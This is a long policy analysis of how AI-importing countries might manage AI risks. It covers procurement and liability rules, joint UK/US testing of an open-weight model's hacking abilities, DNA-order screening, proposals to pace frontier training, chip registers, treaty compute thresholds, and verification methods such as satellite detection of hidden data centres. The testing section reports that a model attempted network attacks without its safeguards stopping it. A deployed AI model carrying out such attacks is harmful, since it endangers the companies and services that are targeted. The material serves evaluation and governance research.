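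These measures mainly protect data. An official who types a secret into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, whereas a ministry that runs the weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. A device ban therefore reduces spying and leaks, but it does not stop outsiders from using the same model to attack the government, or protect a ministry that runs a faulty or insecure model itself.

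A government can also influence private companies through procurement. A 2018 American law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that rely on certain Huawei equipment, even if the contract has nothing to do with that equipment. A government could similarly require its suppliers to use only models that have passed an independent test. Many companies would comply to keep the business, but those that sell nothing to the state would not be bound by the rule, and a small country might attract few bidders.

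### Essential services and liability

Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, larger organisations in energy, transport, health and other sectors must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. An electricity company in Lisbon has these duties whether the attacker uses K3.1 Pro, Claude or no AI at all. It must also consider the risks of any model it connects to its network.

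The directive leaves out most small organisations, although a regional clinic may have weaker defences than a national grid. Governments have also been slow to apply it. In November 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline to write it into national law. (Among the amendments to the British cyber bill was a power to shut down data centres in an emergency, as Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports. It would not affect a copy of a model running in another country.)

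Liability gives local businesses a reason to choose and supervise their models carefully. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the passenger won without needing to know who had trained the model or where.

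The EU has gone further with a revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product. People who give away open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable if a defect injures someone. That gives victims someone local to sue. It doesn't help the victims of an unidentified hacker or a start-up with no money. A business that pays for damage caused by a flaw in an open model is also unlikely to recover the money from a developer in Beijing.

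### Testing foreign models in public

A foreign government can examine an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, because its testers can download the model without asking anyone. They may not have to wait for the weights to be released. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, four days before the model's weights were due.

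The two institutes gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

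That is a useful warning for anyone who runs a small company network. But the simulated network had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 might do worse against a real one. The institutes also called their results preliminary because they could run only some of their tests on Moonshot's hosted version. Publishing the results did not delay the release of the weights.

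The computing for such tests costs little. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Building the networks and hiring people who understand the results is expensive, and few importing countries can do it alone. But they can read what AISI publishes and spend their own money on testing models in local languages or on the systems their hospitals use.

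### Faster patching

Fixing a software flaw stops attackers from using it, whichever AI model they have. In November 2021 the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already using. CISA lists these flaws publicly, and agencies usually have two weeks to fix each new one. The order doesn't cover private hospitals or local governments, and the list can't include a flaw if nobody has noticed attackers using it.

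AI also makes it easier to turn a security fix into an attack. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Users couldn't have protected themselves by updating promptly, because the updates weren't out yet. Firefox's developers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix's code and releasing the update.

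Installing software updates quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. It is sensible for a hospital to test updates before installing them, but testing leaves it exposed for longer to the attacks those updates are meant to prevent.

### Screening DNA orders

NTIA suggested that where a model helps people make dangerous physical things, governments might restrict the materials instead of the model. Synthetic DNA is the usual example. A person who wants to build a virus from a model's instructions normally has to order pieces of the virus's genetic code, and a careful supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. In October 2024 the British government published guidance asking suppliers to do this, but compliance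 was voluntary.

A country without DNA suppliers can regulate its buyers, for example by requiring laboratories to buy only from companies that screen their orders. This would make it harder for an amateur to misuse a model, but screening isn't reliable yet. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, 36 of which shipped them. The following year a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign toxic proteins so that their genetic code looked unfamiliar, and some screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening also can't stop someone who already has the virus or owns a machine that prints DNA.

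### Whether resilience should come first

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to become the central defence against AI risks, and their case is strong for a country that imports its AI. Better security protects a hospital against attacks using Chinese open models or stolen American ones, as well as against ordinary criminals, and Chile can provide it without anyone's permission. Most of these protections, such as backups and prompt updates, would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving. Chile would gain more from them than from banning K3.1 Pro, because a ban would mainly affect the people who obey it.

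Critics of this view reply that defences may lag behind new capabilities. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find their own weaknesses before everyone else can. Whether that is long enough depends on when a defender gets access. Suppose that the gap is 120 days and that finding and fixing the flaws takes 90. A large company that has the closed model from the first day finishes with time to spare, while a public agency that gets it after 45 days does not:

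Company: 120 − 0 − 90 = 30 days early

Agency: 120 − 45 − 90 = −15, or 15 days late

These numbers are hypothetical, but some organisations do get access to new models before others. CEPS reports that Amazon, Apple and Nvidia were among the first to receive Anthropic's Mythos, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for it. The American order in June then ended access for everyone. An importing country that relies on resilience therefore still depends on foreign companies and governments for early access. It would gain more from a promise of early access for its hospitals and power companies than from another report on how a model was trained.

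Biology is the hardest case for resilience. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccine took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and that was exceptionally fast. If open models trailed closed ones by four months in biology, as they do on general tests, a country couldn't count on having a vaccine before the capability spread. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter. A government that worries more about engineered diseases than about hacking has a stronger reason to want dangerous models held back in the countries where developers train them, which requires those countries' agreement.

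## Could countries agree on limits to training and check them?

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

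Postponing a pretraining run from November to January may hurt Anthropic a good deal, but it will hardly postpone any danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress with a model in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI. The estimate assumes that Anthropic carries on with all its other research. Its staff keep testing new methods on existing models, so the January run will be better than the November run would have been. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how far dangerous capabilities are pushed back.

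Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to simulate a similar rule. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of its compute that a company may spend on making models more capable.

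| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI | Larsen and Dean |

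All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they don't confirm one another. They do suggest that a limit on research in general does much more than a pause in one part of it.

### When rivals continue

Even a developer that stopped all its research would hold back a dangerous capability only until a rival reached it. If the leader pauses for d months and its nearest rival is L months behind, the world gets the capability later by:

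the smaller of d and L

Suppose the pause lasts a year. If one American company pauses and the next is two months behind, the world gains two months. If all American companies pause, it gains the length of the American lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. It gains the full year only if China pauses too and nobody else is close behind.

However, the gap between a developer that pauses and its rival can change during the pause. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. A pause might also persuade others to join. Irving defends a conditional version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), in which a company stops training frontier models, moves its researchers to alignment and product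 work, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving admits that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

The United States may be able to slow down more cheaply than its politicians fear. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that its real advantage over China is about nine times as much AI compute, which a few months of delay would not remove. (Epoch AI's estimate is closer to seven times.)

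In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. The AI Futures Project has proposed one that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). In a July letter quoted by Fortune (2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers wrote that the world "lacks" the tools for such a slowdown and asked the US government to support international work on them.

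### Recognising one another's rules

The least demanding kind of agreement is mutual recognition, in which each country keeps its own law but accepts another country's checks in place of its own. The EU and the United States, for example, generally rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. If Britain recognised the EU's regime for AI, companies already checked under it could follow a British rule with little extra work, but recognition would not limit any training run unless British or EU law already did.

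Mutual recognition also requires both sides to have rules. The United States has no binding federal rule on frontier training for the EU to recognise, and California cannot sign a treaty.

A stronger version would certify whole countries. Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it to how international bodies oversee aviation and shipping. In aviation, the US government checks whether other countries supervise their airlines properly, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States. Under the proposal, members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Importing countries could take part because they would be withholding access to their own markets.

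### Making chips conditional on oversight

Belfield's own proposal would enforce rules on training by withholding chips. National rules would first require developers to notify their government of a frontier training run, and later require them to submit a risk assessment before starting one. An International AI Agency would turn these rules into common standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standards could buy them again.

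The plan depends on chips going out of date, because a country then can't stockpile enough of them to stay at the frontier for long and has a continuing reason to comply. Only the few countries that dominate the supply chain would have to enforce the agreement, and Belfield thinks a register of chips could begin with reports from six companies. Unlike the current American controls, the agreement would reward a buyer for supervising its developers.

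Belfield acknowledges that the plan would encourage smuggling, could antagonise China and might look like a club of privileged countries. It would also do little to constrain the United States, where most frontier training happens, because Taiwan, which makes the chips, could not realistically withhold them from American data centres that fail an inspection. The plan would therefore work well against a new host, such as a Gulf state, but would cover American developers only if the US government chose to submit them to it.

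Belfield thought the first version of an agreement would probably leave China out. It would still be very useful to an importing country, as long as the United States accepted inspections, because American companies carry out most of the largest training runs.

### Where treaties would draw the line

The most ambitious proposals would have governments license large training runs and prohibit the largest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Those four, all from 2025, are a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column of the table below shows how soon the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach each prohibition threshold.

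| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Time to reach the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None specified | 10^25 FLOP | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |

The two lower prohibitions would have ruled out GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher ones may not leave much room either. The first model above 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025. If the largest runs have continued to double every six months, they needed 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months, to grow tenfold:

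February 2025 + 20 months = October 2026

A treaty signed now that capped training runs at 10^27 FLOP would probably stop the next generation of models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also forbid training new models like those that many companies already sell.

A low threshold is useful because a fixed prohibition becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, the rate used earlier, the thousandfold difference between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP equals about seven and a half years of progress. Scher and colleagues also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Without one, a developer could greatly improve an existing model while staying under the main threshold.

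Two of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre those faster than 10^20, which is the peak speed of the 100,000-chip cluster. A speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run. A cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. But xAI's planned expansion of Colossus 2 would be 14 times as fast as Aguirre's limit, so owners would have to slow down or break up the largest data centres.

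Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. A business running two copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 22 chips of similar speed, so the treaty could bring inspectors to companies that have never trained a model. Larsen and Dean's cap would affect far fewer organisations. It would also cover experiments, including those too small to reach any of the limits on a single training run.

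### Checking declared chips

Under any of these agreements, each government would first declare its large data centres and the training runs planned there, and the other members would want proof that the list was true and complete.

Cloud companies' billing records already contain some of the evidence needed to check limits on training. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rates 20 methods of control by how close they are to use and considers these records ready now. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but the operators were not trying to fool it, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who are.

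Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, and publish the share of each after an independent auditor has checked the figures. Companies could start doing this without a treaty. These figures would have let outsiders see, for example, how much other research Anthropic continued during its six-week delay.

Rival countries would need stronger checks on a treaty than an auditor's approval. Inspectors could work inside the data centres, install cameras and measure electricity and network traffic. They could also choose part of a declared training run, repeat the calculation and compare the results. Researchers are developing cryptographic versions of this check that would let a developer prove what it trained without showing the inspector its data or methods, but these are not ready for use.

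Meters on the chips themselves are also still at the research stage. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If the work began in January 2027, inspectors could rely on the hardware between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

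Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. They would be easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all the chips, but that may no longer be the case by the time the methods are ready. Ansari recommends requiring only that tampering with a chip leave a trace inspectors can find, like a broken seal, rather than that tampering be impossible.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could enforce an agreement before the new hardware arrives. If inspectors can't tell what some chips are being used for, they can have those chips switched off and check that they stay off. This would work technically, but it would be much more intrusive and expensive than reading a meter, and developers would lose the use of those chips even if they had been complying with the agreement.

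### Tracking new chips and finding hidden ones

A chip register would record each advanced chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. No international register exists, but one would be feasible because so few factories make the chips or their memory that inspectors could visit them all. Belfield also describes checking a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip is 2,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims, the round trip takes at least 20 milliseconds longer.

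A register helps much less with chips that companies bought before it existed, and buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to declare them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but had located the data centres for only 15% of the total. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips untraced.

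Countries can use satellites to look for hidden data centres without the other country's permission. Satellites work well for finding sites with at least 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, which use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. The smaller a site is, the more ordinary it looks. The table shows what is visible from outside a site and how long the site would take to reach three of the proposed thresholds, again assuming its chips run at 40% of peak speed.

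| Chips at the hidden site | What is visible from outside | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling and power system | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too big for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A shipping container with air conditioning | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

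The strictest treaties would be the hardest to check. To enforce a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would mainly need to find very large sites, which are difficult to hide. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find sites with 1,000 chips, and thousands of ordinary data centres are about that size. Spreading a run over many sites would make it even harder to detect.

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government trying hard to conceal a cluster might hide 10,000 chips or more. Electricity records, sales documents and informants could help find such a cluster, though most of these depend on someone inside the country.

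Koopmanschap and Barten deal only with the technical side. They don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's inspectors, or what would happen if one country caught the other cheating. Governments would have to settle both questions before they gave up a training run.

### Where diplomacy stands

No international agreement limits training, and none is close. The organisation with the most relevant technical knowledge is the network of national AI institutes, which grew out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have jointly tested models in languages including Swahili. Belfield hoped that their shared methods would become the first standards of an international agency. So far the network is a forum for researchers and has no power over developers.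 In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American announcement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that this is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments did not agree to discuss superintelligence specifically, or to limit anything.

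Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen in November. Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments have thus agreed on a principle for using AI in war and a way to warn each other of accidents, neither of which would have delayed a training run.

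A channel between two governments for discussing incidents is still useful. If a model from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could quickly find out that it was an accident. But a third country would learn of an incident only if one of the two governments told it, even if the model had attacked a hospital there.

British plans for an international convention focus on 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The government could propose the global convention on AI safety that the Commons committee has called for. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and several large importing countries, such as Brazil and Indonesia, though not Chile or Kenya. But it works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text that limited training.

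### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Many of these proposals copy the arrangements for nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. The treaty allows suppliers to export nuclear material only under those safeguards.

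Belfield argues that AI training resembles uranium enrichment because both need large, expensive sites and equipment that few companies make. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Critics reply that AI is software, which nobody can count or lock up. That is true of a finished model, whose weights anyone can copy, but much less so of the cluster that trains it. The comparison therefore suits rules on training better than rules on finished models.

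The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on what inspectors measure. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount stays much the same from year to year. The compute needed for a given AI capability halves every nine months, so AI inspectors would need to look for ever smaller clusters. If the plutonium figure fell as fast, it would be half a kilogram after three years. A chip is also harder to judge than enriched uranium, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

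Nuclear inspectors have also missed hidden sites. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites Iraq had declared. The agency learned the programme's size only after the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers.

For countries that import AI systems, the greatest difficulty with a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it would require inspections in countries such as Chile and Kenya but exempt the United States and China, where most frontier training happens. The nuclear treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, along with three others, and does not oblige these five to accept the inspections it requires of all other members.

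The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent, because the countries with the most weapons agreed to limit their own. The Soviet Union refused inspections for years, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other checks that needed no access. Later treaties allowed inspectors onto military bases. But Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Companies may also resist inspections. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI developers have secrets worth far more.

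### What importing countries can offer

Importing countries do no frontier training, but they can promise not to host it for developers who want to escape an agreement. Belfield calls a country that accepts such developers a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A limit in the United States and China would be less effective if a company could move its training run to a country with cheap power and no rules. Brazil, Malaysia and the Gulf states could offer to report large runs on their territory and admit inspectors. Countries with no large data centres could make the same promise in advance and give up almost nothing.

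In 1967, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, Latin American governments negotiated a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and all five nuclear-weapon states later promised to respect it. A regional agreement on AI could likewise set terms for hosting AI training before the United States and China agreed on anything, though it would not limit what those two countries did at home.

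Importing countries can also help check compliance. Chile and Kenya host stations in a worldwide network that monitors for nuclear explosions, and the network operates even though the nuclear test ban treaty it serves has never come into force. For AI, customs officers in Malaysia or Singapore could compare their records of server shipments with China's, and electricity companies could report unexplained loads of 10 megawatts. Hospitals and companies whose systems a model has broken into could report what happened, which would show whether developers were declaring all their incidents. Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily collect this information everywhere, and each might trust it more from a third country than from its rival.

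A promise to buy only from developers that comply would add some commercial pressure, particularly if many countries made the same promise. It would not bind developers that publish their weights or keep their best models to themselves.

In return, importing countries could ask for seats on the inspection body, early access to new models for the people who defend their essential services, and a place on the incident channel that the United States and China have so far reserved for themselves. A place on the channel would be the easiest to grant, because neither country would have to delay a training run or let an inspector into a data centre.
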